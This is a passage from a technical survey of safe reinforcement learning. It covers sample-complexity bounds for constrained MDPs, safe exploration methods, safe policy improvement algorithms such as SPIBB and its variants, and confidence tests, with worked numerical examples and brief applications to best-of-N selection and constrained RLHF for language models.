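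As ζ approaches zero, the strict bound goes to infinity. In the zero-limit problems that SB-TRPO addresses, ζ is zero, so the theorem gives no finite bound. When ζ is positive but unknown, the learner can estimate it to within a factor of two using about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) more samples. These extra samples do not change the overall rate.

Later papers extend the analysis to other kinds of CMDP. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) treats cost per step over an unending run, and its strict bound again has a factor of 1/(ε²ζ²). *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) extends the two requirements to CMDPs with a linear structure. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) allows several cost limits. A policy's margin is then its distance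 to the limit it comes closest to breaking, and ζ is the largest margin that any policy achieves, so one barely attainable limit makes the whole problem hard.

### Data from episodes and from records

A generative model can start from any state, but a physical robot has to reach states by acting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) therefore counts complete episodes of H steps, each starting from the beginning. Its algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. The horizon H replaces 1/(1 − γ), and strict feasibility again takes more data by the square of the ratio of the largest possible cost to ζ, here (H/ζ)². Both rates match known lower bounds, so having to reach states by acting does not change how the difficulty scales. The theorems assume a tabular CMDP with a single cost limit,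 and the algorithm takes ζ as an input.

In these theorems, "zero violation" applies only to the policy returned at the end, which is a mixture of all the policies used in training. Liu and colleagues add up the amounts by which each episode's policy is above or below the limit, then take the positive part of the sum. Cautious episodes can therefore offset dangerous ones, which cost regret does not allow. To encourage exploration, their algorithm also underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried, so on a real vehicle the trips that test those actions would be the main safety concern.

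*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) covers the case where a learner has only recorded data and cannot choose what to try. Its central quantity is the coverage coefficient C*, the largest ratio of a state-action pair's frequency under the optimal policy to its frequency in the records. If drivers took the fast route on 1% of recorded trips and the optimal policy takes it on half of trips, C* is 50, and it takes a million recorded trips to get 10,000 on the fast route.

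For a CMDP with one cost limit, any offline method provably needs on the order of SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) recorded transitions. The DPDL algorithm comes within a factor of about 1/(1 − γ) of this bound and returns a policy with no violation. Its stated rate omits the Slater margin ζ, so ζ must be a constant in that analysis. Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound also applies to offline learners, because a simulator can produce a set of records. The data needed for zero violation therefore still has to grow as ζ shrinks.

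### Staying within the limit while learning

A learner that collects its own data on a real machine must also keep every policy it tries within the limit, so it needs a starting policy that is both safe and informative. On the two routes, never taking the fast route is safe but produces no data about its failure rate. Taking it on 5% of trips produces that data and is safe even if the fast route always fails.

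Suppose the learner starts there and recomputes its Hoeffding bound after every fast trip. If the observed failure rate stays near 0.1, the first 100 fast trips take about 660 trips in all, and 10,000 fast trips take about 25,000. A learner that took the fast route half the time from the start would need 20,000 trips to make 10,000 fast ones, so caution adds about 25%. This increase is fairly small because the Slater margin leaves room for exploration. The calculation ignores the added chance of error from each new bound.

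*Optimistic-pessimistic* methods extend this idea to tabular CMDPs. They overestimate the reward of rarely tried actions so that the learner explores them, and overestimate the cost so that it doesn't explore too fast. The learner uses the known safe policy until the data show that another is safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) proves that, with high probability, such a method stays within the limit in every episode if it is given a strictly safe policy. If a strictly safe policy is known to exist but isn't given, a different algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of episodes.

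DOPE, the 2022 method that Wachi and colleagues marked as safe during training, belongs to the same family. According to Liu and colleagues, it assumes a known safe policy with a known expected cost c⁰. Over K episodes of H steps, its total shortfall from the optimal reward is at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{S^2AH^6K}}{b-c^0}.$$

The shortfall per episode falls as 1/√K, where K is the number of episodes. Learning is slow when the starting policy's cost c⁰ is close to the limit b, because the learner can explore only within the gap b − c⁰.

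### A log barrier with sampled gradients

These methods keep a table of every state and action, which is impossible for most robots. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, analyse a policy-gradient method, LB-SGD, that needs neither a table nor a simulator. It maximises

$$V_r(\theta)+\eta\,\log\big(b-V_c(\theta)\big),$$

where η is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls to minus infinity at the cost limit, so the gradient pushes the policy back as it gets close. At each update, the learner estimates the margin and both gradients from a batch of trajectories. It then limits the step size using a lower confidence bound on the margin, so that the next policy stays inside the safe set.

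The total number of samples grows as 1/ε⁶. Under the theorem, every policy stays at least a distance proportional to η from the limit, with η proportional to ε. The gradient of the logarithm divides by this margin, so an error in the estimated margin has an effect about 1/η times as large. With a batch of n trajectories, the resulting error is about 1/(η√n), and reducing it to about η requires n proportional to 1/η⁴. The number of updates grows as 1/η², so the total grows as 1/η⁶. Halving ε therefore takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times in the tabular bounds.

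Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with C-NPG-PDA, an earlier policy-gradient method that needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. That method uses a simulator and guarantees zero violation only on average over its policies. They attribute the extra factor of 1/ε² to safe exploration, but say the rate could instead be due to their algorithm and analysis. They leave a lower bound to future work, and nobody knows whether the extra factor is unavoidable.

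The safety part of the theorem requires the following:

- a known starting policy that lies strictly below the limit
- a policy whose log-probabilities change smoothly with its parameters
- near the limit, a direction in parameter space that lowers the cost at some minimum rate

Without the last condition, policies could come exponentially close to the limit, and the batches needed to keep them safe would become enormous.

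Convergence to a nearly optimal policy also requires Mondal and Aggarwal's assumption about the Fisher matrix. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that tabular softmax policies violate this assumption, and that softmax neural networks violate it as they become deterministic. They give a weaker condition for tabular policies, but it fails on the two routes, where the relevant quantity approaches zero for the safest policies. The bound on the final reward also contains a term for function approximation error.

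### Checking one update at a time

LB-SGD's batch size is known only up to unspecified constants. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) gives an explicit condition that a learner can check before each update. Its algorithm, RL-SGF, chooses the update closest to the estimated reward gradient that keeps a linear estimate of the new cost, plus a term proportional to the squared step length, below a target. With exact values and a small enough step size h, every update from a safe policy produces another safe policy.

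With estimates, the question is how large an error the step can tolerate. Let m̂ be the estimated margin, s the length of the step, α a constant of the algorithm and L the curvature of the cost. If the errors in the cost and in its gradient are both at most

$$M=\frac{(1-\alpha h)\,\hat m+\tfrac12\big(\tfrac1h-L\big)s^2}{1+s},$$

the next policy is safe. The learner therefore needs enough episodes to make both estimates accurate to within M. When the current policy appears safe, the next one is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ if the number of episodes exceeds

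$$\max\left\{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{M^2},\;\frac{2d\,\sigma_g^2\ln(d/\delta)}{M^2}\right\}.$$

Here σ bounds the cost of one episode relative to the limit, σ_g bounds each component of its gradient estimate, and d is the number of parameters.

On the two routes, M is 0.005 when the estimated margin is 0.01, αh = 0.5 and the step is very short. With δ = 0.05, the cost estimate alone then requires about 240,000 trips. For a policy with 1,000 parameters, the gradient condition is about 3,300 times as demanding if σ_g equals σ. Both conditions become impossible to meet near an optimum on the limit, where the margin and the step length go to zero together.

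M depends on the same episodes it is used to assess. This is harmless if the learner fixes the batch size in advance, but Mestres and colleagues suggest adding episodes until the condition holds. A learner that does this has to divide δ among its checks, as with adaptive batches for the policy gradient.

*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) extends the method to several cost limits and lets it reuse old episodes. The new algorithm, RSGF-RL, weights each old episode by how much more or less likely its actions are under the current policy than under the old one. These weights can be huge. If every action has a probability of at least 0.1, the general bound on a ten-step episode grows by a factor of ten billion. A tighter bound applies when the old and new policies are similar. If no action's probability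 differs by more than about 1% between them, the weight over 100 steps is at most about 2.7, and an old episode is worth roughly a seventh of a new one.

Like RL-SGF, RSGF-RL needs bounded rewards and costs, smooth log-probabilities and a step size small enough for the curvature. It also needs a positive lower bound on the probability of every action, which excludes policies that never take a dangerous action. A run can be safe throughout only if its first policy is safe, but the theorem also covers recovery from a policy slightly over the limit. Both algorithms converge to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, RL-SGF only approximately, but neither is guaranteed to find a globally optimal policy.

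### A thousand updates

A guarantee for one update gives little assurance about a whole training run. If each of 1,000 updates has a 5% chance of producing an unsafe policy, about 50 of the policies will be unsafe on average. If the failures are independent, the probability that all 1,000 are safe is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

The standard remedy is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one update fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. To keep the total at 5% over 1,000 updates, each update can have a failure probability of 0.00005. For RSGF-RL with q cost limits, the guarantee over K updates holds with probability at least 1 − 2qKδ, so with one limit and the same 5% total, δ must be 0.000025. For LB-SGD with one limit, the corresponding probability has the form 1 − Kδ.

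The cost condition of RL-SGF depends on δ only through its logarithm, so each of the 1,000 updates needs about 2.9 times as many episodes as a single update with a 5% risk would. Collecting a new batch for every update increases the data far more, bringing the total to about 2,900 times that of the single update. If the learner on the two routes keeps its batches at the old size instead, it has to take the fast route less often. With 100 new fast trips per update and an observed failure rate of 0.1, it may take the fast route 16% of the time instead of 22%. With 10,000 such trips, the share is 41% instead of 45%.

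A learner that does not know when training will stop can give update k a failure probability of 6δ/(π²k²). These probabilities add up to δ over infinitely many updates. At update 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.7 times as much data as it would if δ were split equally over 1,000 updates.

### One guarantee for the whole run

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this accumulation by learning a model of the environment and keeping all the data. Its algorithm, SBSRL, assumes that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. Before training begins, it draws M candidate functions from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. A policy may run only if its expected cost is below a tightened limit under all M candidates. After each episode, SBSRL clips the candidates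 to the range still consistent with the data, which makes this requirement less restrictive.

The guarantee depends on two events, each with probability at least 1 − δ. First, at least one of the original candidates is within ξ of the true function everywhere. Second, the Gaussian process's confidence ranges contain the true function after every episode. If both hold, every policy in the run is safe, so the probability that any policy is unsafe is at most 2δ, regardless of the number of episodes.

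In exchange, SBSRL requires stronger assumptions. The learner must have a prior model and know a bound B on the model's error, measured in a way that also limits how irregular the error can be. It must also have a starting policy that stays below the limit by some fixed amount in every world the prior model allows, not only in the true one. SBSRL guarantees near-optimal reward only relative to policies it can reach from the starting set through a continuous path of safe policies. It may therefore miss a better policy that lies beyond an unsafe region.

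The theorem also demands very many candidates. Leaving out a term that grows as ξ shrinks, M must be at least about

$$\ln(1/\delta)\;e^{\,d_xB^2/2},$$

where d_x is the number of state variables. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, this is about 8,900 for four variables and 1.5 billion for ten. The distance ξ must be tiny as well, because the limit has to be tightened by ξ√d_x T²C/σ_w, where T is the episode length, C the largest cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. For four variables, 100 steps, C = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, keeping this amount below 1 requires ξ to be below 0.000005.

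Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on M can be large, but report that far fewer candidates were enough in practice. On two simulated control tasks with five random seeds each, SBSRL kept the cost limit throughout training, while a version that applied the limit only to the average model broke it, which supports checking many models. They also tested a version with an ensemble of neural networks on a remote-controlled race car, starting from recorded driving data. It earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed safe in three runs. However, the theorem does not cover neural ensembles, and three safe runs alone rule out only failure probabilities above 63% per run, at 95% confidence.

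## How much data does it take to certify a better policy?

A cost limit compares a policy with a fixed number. Often the standard is instead a policy already in use, such as a hospital's treatment rules or the controller of a gas turbine, and the question is whether a new policy would do worse. Safe policy improvement has to answer this from recorded data, because trying out the new policy may be dangerous. Let D be a dataset that the baseline policy π_b has collected. A method solves the problem if the policy π it returns satisfies

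$$\Pr_{D}\big(V_r^{\pi}\ge V_r^{\pi_b}-\tau\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta,$$

where τ is the tolerance and the probability is over the random dataset. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, allow no tolerance and call a policy safe only if it is at least as good as the baseline. Returning the baseline itself always meets both definitions, so the hard part is finding an improvement without losing the guarantee.

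### Testing a candidate on fresh data

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed the most direct solution, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, in 2015. Their method splits the records in two to avoid the optimiser's curse. It uses the first part to choose a candidate policy and the second to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value. The candidate replaces the baseline only if this bound is high enough.

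Thomas and other colleagues later extended the design to *Seldonian algorithms*. The user defines unacceptable behaviour and sets a limit on the probability that the algorithm returns a solution with that behaviour. If no candidate passes the safety test, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of its best guess.

The delivery firm from the discussion of plug-in policies shows how much data such a test needs. A fast trip earns 1, minus 12 if it fails, so its return is either 1 or −11. The baseline, the safe route, earns nothing. With 100 fresh trips and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound equal to the average return minus 1.47. Even if every trip succeeds, the bound is −0.47, so the firm keeps the safe route. It needs at least 216 trips without a failure before it can switch. If the true failure rate were 5%, a fast trip would earn 0.4 on average, and the firm would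 need about 1,350 trips for an even chance of certifying that the fast route is better.

These numbers do not depend on the number of states, but they assume that the firm can test the candidate, and recorded data usually come from the baseline. High-confidence policy improvement therefore uses *importance sampling*, which reweights the recorded episodes, as RSGF-RL does with old ones. If the baseline chooses among four actions with equal probability and the candidate always takes one particular action, only about one recorded episode in a million matches the candidate for ten decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with episode length. But the methods need no model of the environment and work with infinitely many states.

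Uncertainty about the baseline's value makes the test stricter still. The standard test compares the candidate's worst case with the baseline's best case, and Petrik and colleagues point out that even the baseline may fail this test against itself. In their example, the environment is in one of two conditions, and nobody knows which. The baseline earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. One alternative action earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Choosing between the alternatives with equal probability earns 2.5 in the first condition and 1.5 in the second, which beats the baseline by 0.5 in both. The standard test rejects this policy because its worst case, 1.5, is below the baseline's best case, 2. Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies within each condition and maximise the smallest gain. This is the right comparison, but they prove that computing it is NP-hard, so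 an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

### Changing only what the data cover

Laroche and colleagues avoid both importance weights and the NP-hard problem. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), requires a finite number of states and actions and a known baseline. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data.
2. Put every pair with a count at or below a threshold N in the *bootstrapped set*.
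3. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the observed frequencies.
4. Find the best policy in this estimated model, subject to one rule: the new policy takes every bootstrapped action exactly as often as the baseline does.

Suppose the baseline takes three actions in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their estimated values are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, but the third action occurs only four times in the data. The plug-in policy would always take the third action. With a threshold of 10 occurrences, SPIBB keeps the third action's probability at 0.2 and assigns the remaining 0.8 to the second action.

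The rule also stops SPIBB from taking a rare action less often than the baseline does. If the third action had an estimated value of 0.1, SPIBB would still take it 20% of the time. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may take rare actions less often than the baseline, but never more often. In their experiments, it usually performed better and was often safer, but their safety theorem does not cover it.

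A learner can decide where to fall back on the baseline by checking where good policies disagree, instead of by counting visits. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for single decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. Its learner finds the policy that performs best on half the data, along with all policies that perform nearly as well. It then uses the other half to choose one of these near-best policies, modified to defer to an expert or a default wherever it disagrees with the best one. If deferring yields slightly more reward than a random guess, the shortfall from the best available policy shrinks as 1/n with n patients, instead of the usual 1/√n.

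### Thirty-three million visits

The safety theorem for SPIBB gives the tolerance as a function of the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the baseline by more than

$$\tau=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}\;-\;\hat G,$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max bounds the absolute value of any policy, and Ĝ is the gain over the baseline in the estimated model.

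One of the test problems is a 5 × 5 grid with four actions and a single reward of 1 at the goal, so S = 25, A = 4 and V_max = 1. The discount factor is 0.95. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.6 and the factor in front of the root is 80. Without any estimated gain, a tolerance of 0.1 requires

$$N=2\times25.6\times\left(\frac{80}{0.1}\right)^2\approx 32.8\text{ million}$$

visits to *each* state-action pair that the policy is allowed to change. If the data cover all 100 pairs equally, that makes 3.3 billion recorded steps. Laroche and colleagues also derive a threshold for the plug-in policy when every pair has enough data. Its constant is four times smaller, which gives 8.2 million.

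Certification takes less data when the new policy has an estimated gain over the baseline. On the grid, the baseline has a value of 0.4 and the optimal policy has a value of 0.6, so the gain is at most about 0.2. With that gain, 3.6 million visits per state-action pair are enough to certify the new policy with a tolerance of 0.1, and 8.2 million are enough to show that it is no worse than the baseline.

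The grid experiments used thresholds up to about 20. The table shows how large a loss the theorem allows at different thresholds, again without an estimated gain.

| Visits required per pair | Largest loss the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 181 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 328,000 | 1 |
| 2.05 million | 0.4 |
| 32.8 million | 0.1 |

Values cannot fall below zero, so no policy on the grid can lose more than 0.4 relative to the baseline, and a bound of 128 excludes nothing. The algorithm has a safety theorem, but it would be wrong to call these runs guaranteed. Laroche and colleagues come close to doing so when they describe some policies' losses against a strong baseline as "actually predicted by the theory", although at those thresholds the theory is consistent with any loss.

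Their evidence for safety comes from experiments in which they generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and averaged performance over the worst 1% of the resulting policies. On the grid, the plug-in policy often failed badly because the baseline rarely takes some actions, leaving the model with only one or two observations of them. The SPIBB variant without a theorem stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. However, when a random policy had collected the data, SPIBB was not always safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 recorded trajectories.

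Competing methods had the same gap between theory and practice. The best version of high-confidence policy improvement in this comparison used δ = 0.9, which nominally allows the test to be wrong up to 90% of the time.

### A flawed proof and its repair

A hard threshold treats an action seen ten times very differently from one seen eleven times. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces it with a budget. Let e(s, a) be an error bound that shrinks as 1/√n after n visits. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

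$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\;\le\;\epsilon,$$

so it can change well-sampled actions a lot and rare ones only a little.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) show in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that the resulting algorithms, called Soft-SPIBB, are not provably safe, although the original paper claimed they were. The original proof relied on the assumption that uncertainty grows only slightly from one step to the next, with the expected error bound of the next state-action pair less than 1/γ times that of the current pair.

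Scholl and colleagues refute this assumption with a problem in which a single action leads to one of n final states with equal probability. Each final state gets on average 1/n of the visits to the first state, so its error bound is about √n times as large. For example, 1,000 visits to the first state give about 250 to each of four final states, which doubles the error bound, whereas the assumption allows an increase of only 5% at a discount factor of 0.95. Two final states are enough to break the assumption for any discount factor above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also checked randomly generated problems and found no combination of baseline and dataset that met the assumption everywhere at any discount factor above 0.6.

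They repair the guarantee by adding a second condition. In every state, the new policy must choose actions that are at least as good on average as the baseline's, according to returns observed in the data. Their adapted algorithm, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, then loses at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\,G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible return. The proof also requires independent returns for each pair, so several visits to a pair within one episode cannot simply count as separate samples.

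On the grid, a tolerance of 0.1 means ε = 0.005. After 1,000 visits to each of two actions, the policy may move 1.9% of its probability from one to the other. Moving all of it takes about 2.7 million visits to each. This is far below 32.8 million, mainly because the error bound no longer contains the factor 2^S, but most datasets are still too small.

In their main experiments, Scholl and colleagues tuned the algorithms for performance alone. On randomly generated problems, Adv-Soft-SPIBB performed best with δ = 1 and ε = 2. With δ = 1, the guarantee holds with probability at least zero, and at γ = 0.95 it permits a loss of 40 times the largest possible return. They do not claim that the guarantee covers these runs, and they conclude from separate tests that the bounds become useful only with "huge amounts of data".

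### Lowering the threshold

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) tightened the original SPIBB bound by rewriting the problem so that every action has at most two possible outcomes. An estimate of one probability then replaces an estimate of a whole distribution over next states. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, give the resulting threshold as at most

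$$\frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\tau^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{8S^2A^2}{\delta}.$$

The printed formula has τ without the square, apparently by mistake, since the older bound has τ². On the grid, the formula gives 18.3 million visits per pair. The method also allows a numerical search for the exact threshold, which lowers this to about 13.3 million.

The reduction is modest for 25 states but grows with the number of states, S. The logarithm in the older bound contains 2^S, so the required number of visits grows in proportion to S, while in the new bound it grows only with the logarithm of S. With 1,000 states and the other figures unchanged, the older bound requires about 900 million visits per pair and the new one 28 million.

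Engelen and colleagues reduce the requirement further by using knowledge about the environment. In many problems, several state-action pairs share the same unknown probabilities. On a frozen lake, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same on every tile. Their method, parametric SPIBB, adds up the observations from all these pairs and compares the total with the threshold. If all 100 pairs on the grid shared one slip distribution, 13.3 million visits in total would be enough, instead of 13.3 million for each pair.

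They also remove actions that cannot be optimal, which requires no data. They compute each action's value if every random event goes as well as possible and if every event goes as badly as possible, then discard any action whose best case is worse than another action's worst case. The delivery firm could not discard the fast route this way, because its best case of 1 is better than the safe route's 0, but it could discard a toll road that loses money on every trip. A slower method that uses the exact formulas for the probabilities can remove more actions.

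On five test problems, these techniques together reduced the data needed by "multiple orders of magnitude". The savings depend on the assumed structure being right. If one tile is more slippery than the rest, pooling the data gives a wrong estimate for that tile, and more data will not correct it.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for the case where the baseline is unknown and the learner estimates it from recorded actions. A hospital, for example, may have records of what doctors did but no formula for how they decide. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is risky, because SPIBB copies the baseline where data are scarce, which is also where the estimate of the baseline is least reliable. In a small example, SPIBB's success rate fell as the dataset grew, because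 rare events had started to appear but were still too few for accurate estimates. It recovered only with much more data. The paper's own method assigns a value of zero, the lowest possible, to all state-action pairs with too little data.

### Adding a limit on danger

A policy can improve on its baseline and still be dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a *shield*, which removes dangerous actions before SPIBB optimises the policy.

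The shield uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute an interval for each transition probability, and a union bound to split the total permitted failure probability equally among all possible transitions. It then uses the worst-case values within these intervals to compute the highest achievable probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. It blocks actions for which this probability is below a chosen level.

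The grid has about 400 possible transitions. If an action has led to an unsafe state in 10% of its recorded uses, a total failure probability of 0.05 gives an upper limit on the true probability of 32% after 100 visits and 12% after 10,000. These visit counts are much more practical than the SPIBB threshold, although small errors in single transitions can add up over a long episode.

The method assumes the user knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. Its safety level applies from the current state onwards and doesn't count risks already taken. Suppose the required probability of success is 90%, and a vehicle comes to ten junctions in a row, each with a safe road and a shortcut that fails 10% of the time. The shield allows every shortcut, because the vehicle could still drive safely afterwards. A policy that takes all ten shortcuts reaches its target only 35% of the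 time. On four benchmarks, shielding prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. With shielding, the guarantee of improvement applies only among policies the shield allows.

### Neural networks

The methods so far mostly rely on counting visits to individual states, which is impossible when the state is a camera image. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) studies the problem in online learning with neural networks, where each policy serves as the baseline for the next. The agent also learns a *world model*, which predicts rewards and next states from a compressed description of the current state.

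The compression creates a new way to fail. In one of the paper's examples, an action earns 2 in a common situation and loses 2/ε in a rare one that occurs with probability ε, and the network treats the two situations as identical. With ε = 0.01 the loss is 200, so always taking the action loses 0.02 per episode on average. But after 100 trials, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never encountered the rare situation, in which case the action appears to be worth 2.

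Deep SPI limits how fast the policy can change. Each update can multiply an action's probability only by a factor between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.1, an action that the agent takes 1% of the time needs at least 42 updates to reach 50%, which gives the agent time to discover the rare loss.

Delgrange and colleagues prove that updates within these limits never lower the policy's value and eventually reach the optimum. This exact-solve guarantee assumes finitely many states and actions, true advantages and a perfect maximisation. Because the limits apply separately in each state, the best update has an average advantage of at least zero in every state, so the new policy cannot be worse, by the performance-difference identity. A neural network usually cannot adjust each state separately, because the same parameters affect many states. Further theorems bound the error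 from using the world model in terms of its prediction errors. On 57 Atari games, Deep SPI matched or exceeded PPO and an earlier method with a learned model. As with EPRO, these scores give no evidence of whether individual updates lowered the policy's value.

### Tests that hold only with enough data

A finite-sample bound such as Hoeffding's is valid for any number of observations. Other tests reach their stated reliability only as the number of observations grows. High-confidence policy improvement has a version of this kind based on Student's t-test, whose lower bound is

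$$\bar x-t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where x̄ is the average result, s the observed standard deviation and t a tabulated number, about 1.7 for 20 observations and δ = 0.05. The margin is much smaller than Hoeffding's because it depends on the observed variation instead of the largest possible range. But the test is exact only if the results follow a normal distribution. For other distributions it relies on the average becoming approximately normal as n grows.

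Suppose the delivery firm uses it to test the fast route, which really fails 10% of the time and loses 0.2 per trip. With 20 trial trips, there is a 12% chance of no failures. The observed standard deviation is then zero, the lower bound is 1, and the firm switches to a worse route, an error the test was supposed to make at most 5% of the time. With 100 trips, the error rate drops to about 2%.

But 100 trips are not always enough. If failures were ten times rarer and ten times as expensive, the average loss would still be 0.2, but 37% of the time the firm would see no failures in 100 trips and wrongly switch. With Hoeffding's inequality, the firm could not switch until it had made about 21,600 trips without a failure. The t-test lets the firm switch after far fewer trips, but the number it needs to be reliable depends on how rare failures are, which the firm does not know.

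The same distinction appears in work on language models. A simple way to improve a model's answers without retraining it is to generate N answers to each prompt and keep the one that an automatic scorer rates highest. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this method, using the model's ordinary behaviour (N = 1) as the baseline. A larger N always raises the average score, but it can favour answers that the scorer wrongly rates highly. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy with one scorer rose and then fell as N increased.

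To choose N safely, the developer has records of single answers and their true rewards, such as whether users were satisfied. This is again an importance-sampling problem, but here the weights are manageable. If an answer scores higher than a fraction F of the model's answers to the same prompt, and no two answers tie, its weight is

$$N\,F^{\,N-1}.$$

With N = 8, an answer that beats 90% of the others has a weight of 3.8, while a median answer has a weight of 0.06 because it would rarely be the best of eight. No weight exceeds N, however long the answers are, and the developer can estimate F by generating more answers. The method combines these weights with predicted rewards to reduce variance.

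The safe selection rule studied by Schweisthal and colleagues computes lower confidence bounds on the improvement over the baseline for all candidate values of N at once. It chooses the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. They prove that the chosen N is no worse than the baseline with probability at least 1 − α − o(1), where α is the chosen error rate. The o(1) term goes to zero as the number of recorded prompts grows, but the theorem does not give its size for any particular number of prompts. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic, like that of the t-test.

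Simulations show roughly how far off the approximation can be. For N = 256, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 94.0% of the time with the full method and 88.7% with importance weights alone. Both figures were close to 94% for N = 8. In the mathematics experiments, which used three language models and two scorers, the safe rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimated value.

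A finite-sample guarantee would be possible, but it would take a lot of data for large N. If the developer knew every F exactly and rewards were between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 9,600 recorded prompts to estimate the value of N = 8 with a one-sided margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence. For N = 256, it would require 9.8 million. Sharper inequalities that use the variance of the weights would require fewer.

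Chittepu and colleagues (2025) apply the Seldonian design to the training itself in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. The language model then learns to be helpful under a deliberately strict limit on the harm score. It passes the final safety test only if an upper confidence bound on its expected harm score is within the actual limit.

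Because the trained model can answer new prompts, this test needs no importance weights. For scores between 0 and 1, about 600 independent prompts are enough for a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of model size. But the guarantee applies to the learned harm score, so it does not cover dangerous answers that the scoring model rates as harmless.

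## What changes when transitions are noisy?

Transition noise makes a safe learner's estimates vary from batch to batch, so the learner misjudges how risky a policy is. It also makes outcomes vary from episode to episode, even when the learner knows the risks exactly. More data reduces only the variation in the estimates.

On the two routes, suppose the learner has made n fast trips and uses the observed failure rate to predict the cost of the next one. If the true failure rate is q, the expected squared error of this prediction is

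$$\underbrace{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}_{\text{estimation variance}}+\underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{outcome variance}}.$$

With q = 0.1, the outcome variance is always 0.09. The estimation variance is 0.0009 after 100 trips, or 1% of the total, and 0.000009 after 10,000. A learner that knows the failure rate exactly and follows the optimal policy still fails on 5% of trips, so it has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 trips.

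### Proofs that need deterministic transitions

In a deterministic environment, an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, so trying it once is enough to learn the transition. When transitions are random, each try shows only one possible outcome, and even 100 tries can miss a rare one.

Some well-known proofs of safe exploration assume determinism without using this one-visit argument, because their agents know the transitions in advance. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, study a rover on unknown terrain. The rover knows where each move leads but not which states are safe. Each state has a safety value that must stay above a threshold, and the rover can take noisy measurements of it. Neighbouring states have similar values, so measurements in one state provide information about the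 next. The rover may enter a new state only if three conditions hold:

- a high-probability lower bound on the state's safety value is above the threshold
- the rover can reach the state from the states it already knows to be safe
- from there, it can return to those states without crossing an unsafe one

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state or getting stuck. In this theorem, only the measurements are noisy, so the rover can average out the noise. Except with one small probability, the confidence bounds stay correct for the whole exploration, however many moves the rover makes.

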